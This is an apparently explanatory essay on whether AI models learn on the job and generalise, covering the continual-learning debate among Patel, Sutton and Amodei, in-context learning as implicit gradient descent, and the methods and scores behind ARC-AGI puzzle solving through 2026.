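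Developers could also try keeping the whole history in the context window. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become worth their pay, so perhaps the window could be made large enough to hold six months of work. Patel replies that the window is a very inefficient way to store information. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, he calculates that each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes of memory, about 35 million times the 0.075 bits that training stores in the weights per token of training data. At that rate, a context of one million tokens would need some 320 gigabytes. But this argument applies only to storing the context in full, and Patel himself says that researchers already have several workable ways to shrink it.

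### Retraining the next model on last month's work

A company could also collect what its models did last month and train the next version on it. No copy of the model would learn while it worked, but every copy of the next version would have learned from that work. In a comment on the 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, pointed out that the scenario describes this happening every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. He called the early version "janky", but users might not be able to tell nightly retraining from continual learning.

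Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital system could do so once and pass the result on to its copies. Frequent replacement of models can also make learning by individual copies less attractive. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks what would happen to such learning when the model resets every two months. Lessons that one customer's copy had stored in its weights would not automatically carry over to the new model, though written notes could.

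Patel answers that shared retraining works only for what many users have in common. His example is Cursor, a code editor whose Tab feature suggests edits and learns from whether users accept them. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, all of which help train the same skill. A single company generates far less data about how its departments fit together or which mistakes keep recurring. A person could learn this from a few weeks of work, but Patel thinks a model can't with current training methods.

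If the shipping firm from the earlier example and thousands of others run into the same new customs rule, the next model can learn it from all of them. But the fact that one client always sends its documents late, and that a particular colleague knows how to hurry it up, will barely affect a shared training run. The firm may also not want these facts in the training data, because competitors use the same model.

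Developers could instead train a separate version for each customer. In another comment on the 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that companies hadn't made this easy to use. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and updating on it, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each update, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree that were already shrinking. If he is right, the problem Patel describes is a missing product feature, at least for podcasting. Neither of them reports an experiment on a real workplace's data, which would be needed to settle this.

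Some work is also hard to learn by retraining because nobody can repeat it. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task and find out which approach worked, but they can't fight the same court case or build the same business a thousand times, and the result may take years. Patel thinks a model would have to learn a lot from a single attempt at such work.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also used the companies' own spending as evidence. They were paying for practice environments to teach models how to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which he argued would be a waste if models were about to learn such things on the job as people do. This is reasonable evidence that the companies weren't counting on models learning that way soon, though they might just have wanted models to be better at Excel in the meantime.

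### Their positions in late 2026

Patel still largely holds that models don't learn on the job, but he no longer expects this to make progress slow. In mid-2026 he described how such learning might work by the end of 2027. A model would work alongside someone for a week, and if that person approved of the result, the developers' software would train what it had learned into the weights. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly within a year. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that this was most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will soon take over AI research, where it is often easy to measure whether an idea worked, and that this will produce the abilities models still lack.

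Eleven days later he said that the lack of basic learning abilities still held models back. His evidence is mostly his own experience as an employer, and he reports no comparison in which a model and a new editor get the same feedback for six months. In the same discussion, he said that people very quickly master video games they have never seen, while current AIs don't. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against that claim, though he may still be right about commercial video games, which are much longer and more complicated.

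Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had expected a solution sooner. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January that he predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning would arrive in 2026.

Sutton's position has changed less. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning while they operate. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and argued in June that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. Mathematics provides a counterexample, as Patel describes an AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours that autumn. Sutton could reply that proofs can be checked, and he had already treated mathematics as a special case in 2025, but his claim is too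 broad as stated.

Sutton now gives language slightly more credit. In 2025 he called it a small veneer on the intelligence that people share with other animals, but in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", so he doesn't think neural networks are inherently unable to keep learning. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that learns continually on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of* gives a timetable of five to ten years and mentions that Silver also has a new lab.

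## The case that models already generalise and learn enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that models need the kind of learning that Patel and Sutton say they lack. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that broad training and a long context window might be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for very powerful AI. Anthropic sells these models, so he has a financial interest in the answer, but published research supports part of his case.

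### How a network with fixed weights can learn

GPT-3 made in-context learning famous. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), describes learning at two speeds. Training slowly changes the model's weights, while in-context learning happens quickly and leaves them unchanged. Many training documents set up a pattern and continue it, as when a manual defines a term and then uses it. The pattern differs from one document to the next, so memorising it helps little, but a procedure for working it out from the earlier part of the document helps every time. If training produces such a procedure, the model has learned how to learn, which researchers call meta-learning.

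Suppose a prompt demonstrates an invented rule twice and then asks for a third case:

```
lamp    →  amplo
stone   →  toneso
bread   →  ?
```

The rule moves the first letter to the end and adds an "o", so the answer is "readbo". A model that gets this right must have used the two demonstrations, because the word "bread" alone doesn't determine the answer.

Brown and colleagues ran a similar test with invented words. They told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked it to use the word in a sentence. The model wrote that people "screeghed at each other" for several minutes, making up a past tense for the verb. The researchers tested five words in one sitting, kept every result and found all the sentences at least plausible. Five sentences are not much evidence, but GPT-3 can't have memorised how to use words the researchers had just made up.

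It may seem odd that a network can learn anything while its weights stay fixed. But a spreadsheet that fits a line to whatever data someone pastes in doesn't change its formulas either. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a network can work in the same way. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Take two examples, in which 1 goes with 3 and 2 goes with 6, and ask what goes with 3. A very small model that multiplies its input by a single weight, starting from 0, would take this first step (with a step size of 0.2):

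```
new weight  =  0.2 × (1×3 + 2×6) / 2  =  1.5
prediction  =  1.5 × 3                =  4.5
```

The right answer is 9, and further steps would approach it. The same prediction also comes straight from the examples, without any weight to change:

```
prediction  =  0.2 × (3 × [1×3]  +  6 × [2×3]) / 2  =  4.5
```

This calculation multiplies each example's answer (3 or 6) by the number in brackets, which compares that example's input with the new input, and adds up the results. Attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier text, does much the same thing.

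Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent. They then trained small networks on made-up problems of this type, each with a new random rule. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one such step, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they had learned to make each step more effective.

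*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) applies the idea to GPT models and calls in-context learning "implicit finetuning". On this account, the demonstrations produce something like weight changes, which attention applies on top of the model's existing weights. The derivation again relies on simplified attention. Von Oswald and colleagues only hypothesised that full language models use gradient descent, and they expected their findings to explain a limited part of what happens in those models. Still, fixed weights alone don't rule out learning, because their result shows that training can put a real learning algorithm inside a network, though not how good the one inside Claude or GPT-6 is.

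It is also hard to tell whether a model has learned a rule or recognised one. The rule that turns "lamp" into "amplo" is close to Pig Latin, which turns it into "amplay", so a model that knows Pig Latin only has to notice that the ending has changed. Chollet could say that the model retrieved a stored program and adjusted it. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave this question open.

*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) supports both sides to some extent. It starts from the premise that pre-trained models need more text than people do to learn words, and more examples of each word. The researchers therefore trained models on exercises in which they saw a few sentences containing a new word and had to produce another sentence using it. On a test of classifying new words, models trained this way did nearly as well as Meta's Llama-3 8B, which had trained on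 far more data. So practice at learning does make a model better at it, but ordinary pre-training seems an inefficient way to provide that practice.

If in-context learning is a general ability, models should need fewer demonstrations as they improve, even for rules that don't closely resemble any in their training data. Brown and colleagues found that larger models gained more from additional examples, but they couldn't tell how far the tasks were from the models' training data.

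### Training on almost everything

Amodei also argues from the history of language models. He told Patel that GPT-1 trained on about a billion words of mostly fiction, and getting better at fiction didn't help it much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which covered far more subjects, and it began to generalise. He remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the list using a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact task. He thinks reinforcement learning is now following the same course, as training expands from mathematics competitions to programming and then to many other tasks.

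This is a claim about transfer, meaning that practice at some tasks improves a model at others. A less ambitious claim is that training can cover most office work, however badly models generalise. That work consists mostly of common tasks, which companies can train models on, so a model will seldom face anything far from its training. Patel, although a critic, explains well why this makes economic sense. Nobody would hire a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, but a model can do that reading once, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

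People who make the coverage claim accept Chollet's definition of intelligence but deny that it matters much. By his formula, a model that handled every job this way would be very skilled but not very intelligent, and someone who only wants a tax return done might not care. Chollet had already granted in his 2024 interview with Patel that memorised skill could automate many things as long as the tasks stayed the same, but he objected that the world keeps changing, so nobody can prepare a system for all of it. Sutton's big world hypothesis is the same objection. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Javed apply it to simulated practice and call synthetic data "a big mistake".

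How much this matters depends on how much work is unusual, which Patel considers a question about jobs more than about AI. He thinks software engineers face problems far from the training data every day, and in June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for them would be higher in 2028. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* is more optimistic about AI in the long run, arguing that missing data will slow the early stages of AI-driven progress but won't stop it from accelerating, and that AI will then quickly automate most economic work. Even if the gaps do eventually close as this implies, they could still be large now.

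Covering every skill in training also isn't enough, because tasks combine skills. There are about 166 million ways to choose three skills out of 1,000. A company could train a model on all 1,000 skills but not on every combination, so the model would have to combine skills in ways it hadn't been trained on. That requires some transfer, of a kind that Chollet thought neural networks were bad at.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. If skills transferred well, companies shouldn't need to buy data for each one. Yet Patel describes job listings for specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files, and says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Amodei answered that Anthropic isn't trying to teach every skill, just as pre-training doesn't try to show a model every possible sentence. He said that a good deal of what models learn from tasks with checkable answers already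 carries over to tasks without them. He gave no figures, and he had a little doubt about work such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

Models have been slower to master computer use than programming, even though it is easy to check, for example, whether a model ordered the right item. Patel thinks one underrated reason is that models can't practise on real websites by mass repetition, since Amazon would block a thousand bots that tried the same checkout. This suggests that skill at programming carried over to using websites less than one might hope. Amodei could point to scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, which rose from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. This progress is rapid, but it doesn't show how much came from transfer and how much from direct practice.

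A developer could test Amodei's view by leaving one field out of a model's post-training and checking whether the model still improved at it as training in other fields expanded. If he is right, it should improve, and each new skill should need less expert data than the last. The argument from coverage alone requires neither result, but it does require the supply of new data to keep up with changes in the work.

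### Low scores and bad tests

A low score may also mean that the test didn't bring out what a model could do. Researchers call bringing it out elicitation. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same set of trivia questions in three ways:

| What the prompt contained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| An instruction only | 64.3% |
| An instruction and one example | 68.0% |
| As many examples as would fit | 71.2% |

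The examples didn't contain the answers to the other questions, so GPT-3 must already have had the knowledge to answer them. The examples presumably showed it what kind of answer to give. Brown and colleagues say an instruction without examples is sometimes "unfairly hard", even for people. Someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, for example, may not know what to put in it.

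The general argument is that a model that succeeds at a task has shown the ability, but one that fails may still have it and just not have shown it under those conditions. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 in different setups, and OpenAI's experiment with memory on that benchmark is also relevant.

Without some limits, though, the argument about poor elicitation could excuse any failure. It is convincing when someone chooses the setup before seeing the tasks, uses it for all of them and gives no hints about the solutions. If a person has to write a new prompt for every puzzle, that person is doing some of the generalising. Poor elicitation also can't easily explain every low score. GPT-3 struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference even when the prompt contained many examples, most likely because it lacked the ability.

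The trivia result also complicates the claim about in-context learning. A higher score after adding examples doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the task from them, because the examples may only bring out what it can already do. A model that uses an invented word correctly, however, must at least have learned the word's meaning.

### What people start with

Amodei accepts that people learn from far less data than models do and calls this a puzzle, but he told Patel that the comparison leaves out evolution. People are born with brains that already have regions connected to particular senses, whereas a network starts with random weights. He therefore places pre-training between evolution and what a person learns over a lifetime, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

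Patel replies that the human genome is too small to contain the results of pre-training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. (The genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it would fit into 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) He suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning happens during a person's life. If so, the advantage people get from evolution is a better way of learning, which is what the critics say models lack.

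Sutskever considered the same defence in 2025. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that evolution might well explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. It might also help explain why teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, since he thinks he could recognise cars well enough for driving when he was five. But people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which their ancestors had no use for. He concluded that people may simply have better machine learning.

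This argument is strong for programming but weaker for ARC, because evolution may have given people some of the core knowledge that the puzzles assume. A person sees the grid as a coloured picture, using a visual system that evolved to pick out objects, while a language model usually receives it as rows of digits. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from abilities people already have when they start the puzzles.

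Amodei's defenders could also count what children see and hear as data. Patel estimates that this would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and that models would still use between a hundred and ten thousand times as much. He doubts that sensory data explains much, because deaf and blind people are just as intelligent as everyone else.

The size of the brain doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Patel puts it at 100 trillion connections, against about 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. Larger networks do learn from less data, but the best-known formula for this, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, sets a limit:

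```
error  =  minimum  +  A / weights^0.34  +  B / data^0.28
```

An infinitely large network would remove only the middle term of the formula. When developers balance size and data well, that term is about as large as the last one, so the infinitely large network could reach the same error with roughly a tenth of the data. But Patel estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient with data than current models. The formula describes current network designs, so a different design might do much better.

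Patel's most difficult objection for Amodei is that if pre-training makes up for evolution, a pre-trained model should be able to pick up a new skill about as quickly as an educated person. But unless it learns within the context window, a model in effect needs a hundred professors to learn another programming language, which a person who has finished school does not. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on learning within the context window.

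Human generalisation has limits too. Sutskever told Patel that a human being is not an AGI, because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to keep learning. He imagines a superintelligent system as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who still has to learn to be a doctor or a programmer. By that standard, it would be fair to judge a model on how good it is at a job after six months, but not on whether it knows the job on its first day.

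### Six months in the job

Amodei thinks broad training can give a model general skill, and the context window can give it the knowledge particular to one workplace. In programming, for example, a new engineer might take six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read it into its context. He says lack of experience at the company is not high on the list of complaints about Claude Code. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as a memory. Amodei took this as support, because it meant that in at least one job, everything a person had to learn could fit into the context.

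He estimated that a million tokens could hold days of human learning, and that reading a million words would take him days or weeks. Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour gives a longer estimate, 500 hours, or about three months of eight-hour working days. But this counts only words, and a video editor works mainly with pictures and sound. Patel points out that video fills the context window much faster.

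Even if six months of work fits into the context window, the model has to use it well. Patel told Amodei that people find models get worse when the context is very long. Amodei replied that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it later offers to customers, and he called longer contexts an engineering problem. Patel later took this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't necessarily prepare a model for long ones.

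The theory of learning to learn gives some reason to share that worry. If a model gets its learning procedure from patterns in its training text, it should be best at the kinds of learning found in that text. Books and web pages often define a term and then use it, but they rarely record everything a person did, mistakes included, while getting better at a job over six months. In-context learning explains quite well how a model picks up a rule within a session, but not yet how it would learn over months. Developers could train models on much longer tasks, and the defenders have to predict that this will work.

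Amodei was not certain that it would be enough. He told Patel that there was also a good chance of solving continual learning in the next year or two, and Transformer quotes him as saying in August 2025 that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". In another interview in February 2026, he said he was sceptical that continual learning was necessarily needed, and that leaving it out might make AI systems safer. His view is hard to disprove because it holds that continual learning may be unnecessary and, if it is needed, may be solved soon.

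But Amodei did make one checkable forecast. Patel asked when he would be as happy with an AI as with a human editor after six months of working together. Amodei guessed one to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2029, and called this roughly a 50/50 hunch. He was at least 95% confident it would happen within ten years. In late November 2026, Patel still said that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. If a model can do the job by early 2029 with only its context and notes, Amodei will have been right that changing the weights is unnecessary. He could still be right about the date if the model has to change its weights, but Patel will then have been right about what was missing.

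## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: how the grid puzzles were solved

When a language model answers an ARC puzzle directly, it writes the output grid digit by digit, starting in the top-left corner. This gives it no way to propose a rule, test it on the demonstrations and try another if it fails. GPT-4 solved almost none of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks this way, and GPT-4o solved only 5%.

Much simpler programs did better. The first ARC contest, held in 2020 on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, drew 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. Similar solvers dominated for another three years, and ARC Prize lists 30% as the best score of 2023. All the methods that overtook them let a neural network work on the puzzle in some way before giving its final answer.

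### Writing thousands of programs

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, each an attempt at the puzzle's rule. He ran them on the demonstration inputs and threw out any program that got an output wrong. He ran the rest on the test input and submitted the most common answers. This method scored 50% on public tasks.

The method works because checking a program against the demonstrations is cheap. Suppose a model has only one chance in a thousand of writing a correct program for some puzzle (an invented figure). If the attempts are independent, then

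```
chance that at least one of 8,000 is correct  =  1 − 0.999^8000  ≈  99.97%
```

Real attempts are not independent. A model that misreads the picture may repeat the mistake in all 8,000 programs it writes, so extra samples help only if the model occasionally finds the right idea. A program can also pass the demonstrations and still be wrong, as the rule about the left-hand column showed in the small colour-spreading puzzle.

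GPT-4o could evidently write correct programs for many puzzles that it could rarely answer directly, which supports the defenders' argument that low scores can reflect poor elicitation. But it relied on a search that Greenblatt designed and a Python interpreter that checked the programs. This method resembles the guided program search that Chollet had recommended, except that it used a general-purpose programming language with no core knowledge built in.

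### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training changes the network's weights for each puzzle. But each puzzle has only about three demonstrations, far too few to train on in the usual way. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues showed how to get more training data from them, and that year's best contest entries used the same idea.

1. Hide one demonstration's output and treat that pair as the test. With three demonstrations, this gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
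2. Turn and mirror the grids. A square has eight orientations, so the three practice puzzles become 24. Swapping the colours gives many more. The program changes every grid in a practice puzzle in the same way, so the puzzle still has a consistent rule. If objects fell downwards in the original, they might all fall to the left.
3. Train the network on these practice puzzles for a short time. To save memory, systems often adjust only a small set of added weights.
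4. Show the network the real test input in several orientations, turn its answers back and choose among them.
5. Discard the weight changes and start again on the next puzzle.

A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 contest with a system of this kind. Its network generated candidate grids cell by cell and abandoned any partial grid whose probability fell below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, for example, no more than ten complete grids can survive, because the probabilities of all possible grids add up to one. The ARChitects (2025) call their method for the final choice a product of experts. The network rates each candidate in every orientation, and the program multiplies the ratings. Here are two candidates with invented numbers:

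| | Upright | Rotated | Mirrored | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| Candidate B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.042 |

A looks better in two of the three views, but B scores seven times higher overall because it is plausible in all three. A grid that seems right only when upright probably does so because of a quirk in how the network reads rows of digits.

The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports a best score of 55.5% for the year, up from 33% before the contest. Another team, MindsAI, achieved that score but could not win because it had not published its code.

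This progress came from neural networks, which Chollet thought poorly suited to exact rules, and the winning entry did not write explicit programs. But it did rely on its developers' knowledge of ARC. For example, they knew that a rotated puzzle is still a valid puzzle, and they built this into the training. In Chollet's formula, this raised the system's priors.

### Long reasoning, and what it cost

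OpenAI's o3 needed no such special machinery. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the details of its two computing settings on the semi-private tasks, from which one can work out how much the model wrote in each attempt:

| | Score | Samples per task | Tokens for 100 tasks | Tokens per sample | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower setting | 75.7% | 6 | 33.5 million | about 56,000 | $26 |
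| Higher setting | 87.5% | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 | $4,560 |

OpenAI gained the extra 12 points by having the model attempt each puzzle 1,024 times instead of six. The length of each attempt is the same in both rows, so the gain didn't come from thinking longer. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o was already there at six attempts, so it must have come from the reasoning itself.

Chollet speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged which were promising, perhaps somewhat as AlphaZero searches through chess moves. The token counts are also consistent with o3 writing one long chain per attempt and correcting itself along the way. He also pointed out that a model can misjudge a chain of reasoning written in words, whereas Greenblatt's method could check a Python program by running it on the demonstrations.

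OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. OpenAI released a different version to the public the following April.

The cost figures for o3 are uncertain, because ARC Prize first estimated them before OpenAI had published a price and has revised them since. Jeremy Berman, a programmer who later beat o3's lower score, wrote in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that his system was 25 times more efficient, based on costs of $8.42 a task for his system and $200 for o3. At the revised o3 cost of $26, the factor falls to about three. Both systems cost more than the roughly $5 a task that ARC Prize had paid people.

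### Version 2 and the refinement loop

ARC-AGI-1's designers knew it was vulnerable to brute force. ARC Prize estimated that brute-force enumeration could solve up to half of it. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) explains that for ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and tested the rest on people. At least two people solved each evaluation task within two attempts, according to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026).

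Chollet had guessed that ARC-AGI-2 might bring o3's score below 30% even with a great deal of computing power. In May 2025, he and his colleagues reported that o3 scored about 3%. The puzzle format had not changed, yet o3 lost nearly all of its earlier success, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules. A more modest reading is that o3 could find one rule at a time but could not handle the interacting rules in ARC-AGI-2.

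Writing programs to solve the puzzles also became harder. Lewis Hemens and a colleague spent about three months on this approach and ended with 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two of 120 tasks, according to Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*.

Letting a system revise its attempts worked better. ARC Prize calls this a refinement loop. In the small colour-spreading puzzle from earlier, a model first proposes "copy the top-left cell everywhere". The software applies this rule to all the demonstrations and reports that pair 1 is right and pair 2 is wrong, along with the cells that differ. The model then uses this report to propose "find the coloured cell and fill the grid with its colour", which passes on every pair. The software needs only the demonstrations for this check, so it doesn't reveal the hidden answer.

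Berman's system works on many candidates at once and keeps improving the best, which resembles evolution. In 2024 he used it to evolve Python programs and scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. In 2025 he switched to evolving instructions in plain English and scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. English can express a vague but useful notion such as "the odd one out", which a Python program would have to spell out. However, a model has to carry out the English instructions and may make mistakes.

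Eric Pang kept Python and added a library so that code that had proved useful on one puzzle could be reused on the next. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists the result as 77.1% on version 1, at an estimated $2.56 a task, and 26.0% on version 2. Pang's system is one of the few on ARC that carry something over from one puzzle to another.

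The company Poetiq built software that runs Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop. Chollet and colleagues report that this raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much. According to ARC Prize (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at the time for a commercial model without such help, 37.6% at $2.20 a task.

Such loops improved weak models as well as strong ones. The AI company Imbue (2026) used one to raise the open model Kimi K2.5's score on the public version 2 tasks from 12.1% to 34.0%, at $2.67 a task. The Decoder reported that Poetiq replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and measured 75% without retraining the model, though this was before any official run on the semi-private tasks. Johan Land's search system, which he describes in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), reached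 an official 72.9% in February 2026, at $38.99 a task.

These results could count as a success for language models or as a sign of what they lacked. The same model with the same weights did far better when software made it check its work, so it already had part of the ability to find the rules. But people don't need someone else to build them a checking procedure, and Chollet and colleagues observed that the procedures of 2025 were specific to ARC. They expected companies to build general versions into their model services.

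### The contest on four graphics cards

Unlike the commercial scores, the Kaggle contest measures what a system can do with limited computing power and no internet access. An entry has twelve hours to attempt 240 hidden tasks on four Nvidia L4 cards, which are modest for AI hardware. That comes to twelve minutes of one card's time per task.

Two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won in 2025 under the name NVARC, scoring 24.03% on the private tasks at $0.20 per task. They adopted the ARChitects' approach and trained a network with 4 billion weights on 3.26 million examples, most of which came from artificial puzzles and altered copies of them. They then retrained the network on each test puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. They had switched to a network that fills in the whole grid and repeatedly revises it, instead of writing it cell by cell.

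In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching high accuracy on the grid puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but that doing it efficiently still needed fundamental science and new ideas.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) shows how much an entry could gain from engineering alone. Nguyen and Trinh made 189 runs on the semi-private tasks within the contest's limits. They first tried to improve NVARC's network by training it further. A program generated 12,000 artificial rules, no two of which behaved the same, and 95,993 puzzles to go with them. None of the networks they trained on these did better than one they had trained on 1,920 real puzzles. The real puzzles, together with better scheduling, raised the average score from 28.96% to 33.06%.

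This is only weak evidence against the view that enough practice material will cover everything. NVARC's network had already trained on millions of artificial examples and may have had little to gain from more. The artificial puzzles also differed from real ones, in that only about a tenth of their outputs had the same shape as the input, compared with about 70% in the public evaluation set.

Nguyen and Trinh had more success when they replaced NVARC's network with general reasoning models. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the cards could produce about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. They therefore gave every puzzle a first attempt before giving any a second. They stopped the model's reasoning at a fixed length, then had it write a Python program for the rule it had found. If the program reproduced the demonstrations, its output served as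 a second answer, which was usually right. These measures and some additional training raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%, with most of the gain coming from how they ran the model.

Nguyen and Trinh's best entry used a larger model from the same family. Part of this model is divided into many small subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. Nguyen and Trinh removed the experts that mattered least for ARC puzzles and used the freed memory to work on more puzzles at once. The entry scored 56.67%.

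It was far from enough to win. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that ARC Prize announced the results on December 4. Four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks, the threshold that nobody had reached in the two previous contests. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. All the winning entries are open source and can run offline.

Chen's system had the same time and hardware limits as NVARC, so it can't have cost much more than $0.20 a task to run at the same prices. The winning score nearly quadrupled in a year with no increase in the computing budget. Either the new ideas that Chollet and colleagues thought necessary arrived within eleven months, or improving efficiency also turned out to be mostly an engineering problem. Some of the progress surely came from outside the contest, because entrants could start from better open models. The $0.20 excludes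 the cost of training those models.

### The commercial models in late 2026

Commercial models no longer need outside help to solve the grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* shows Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% on version 1 and 89.2% on version 2 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% and 95.8% in November. Its version 2 score is equivalent to leaving about five of 120 tasks unsolved.

Ten entries on that list, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, share the top score of 98.5% on version 1, so the test no longer distinguishes between the best models. The most natural explanation for the tie is that they all fail on the same one or two tasks, which may be ambiguous or contain a mistake.

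Long reasoning accounts for a good part of these scores. ARC Prize tested Qwen3.8-27B on version 2 at different levels of reasoning effort, with the same weights each time. Nguyen and Trinh quote scores of 22.8% at the low setting and 42.4% at the highest, which cost $0.45 a task. But more reasoning isn't always necessary. On one puzzle from version 1, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while a version of it that reasons for longer used 138,000 and got the same answer.

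Not every new model does well on these puzzles, either. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which ARC Prize tested in October 2026, scored 22.7% on version 1 and 1.9% on version 2. Claims that language models can or can't solve these puzzles are therefore still too general.

### Solvers that can do nothing else

Other researchers have tried to find out how small an ARC solver can be. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, less than a thousandth of what a small language model has. It keeps a draft answer and a set of numerical working notes. In each round it updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the draft and the old notes, and then uses the notes to correct the draft. After up to 16 rounds it submits the result. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a successor that scores 50.0% and 8.3%.

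The design goes back to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has one part for slow, abstract planning and another for quick detail, a division inspired by the brain. ARC Prize examined the model in August 2025 by changing one component at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size did almost as well as the two-part design, but repeatedly correcting the answer made a large difference. Most of the model's score came from training on the demonstrations of the puzzles it had to solve, and training on other puzzles added fairly little. The model was, in effect, another case of test-time training combined with refinement.

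CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is even smaller. It has 76,000 weights, which start from random values on every puzzle and are trained only on that puzzle. It relies on the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that allows the shortest description. Someone could send the three output grids of the colour-spreading puzzle by listing all 12 cells, or by sending the rule once and letting the receiver apply it to the inputs. For larger grids, the rule is much shorter than the list. CompressARC trains its network to describe the whole puzzle as briefly as possible, and the missing output grid comes out as part of the description. It solves 20% of the version 1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes for each on a gaming graphics card.

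The most striking score comes from Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Its transformer has 75 million weights and a vocabulary of 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four for punctuation such as the end of a row. It has never read a word of text. Three choices did much of the work:

- Each cell comes with its row and column number, so that the network doesn't have to reconstruct a picture from a string of digits.
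- The training puzzles appear in many recoloured, rotated and enlarged versions.
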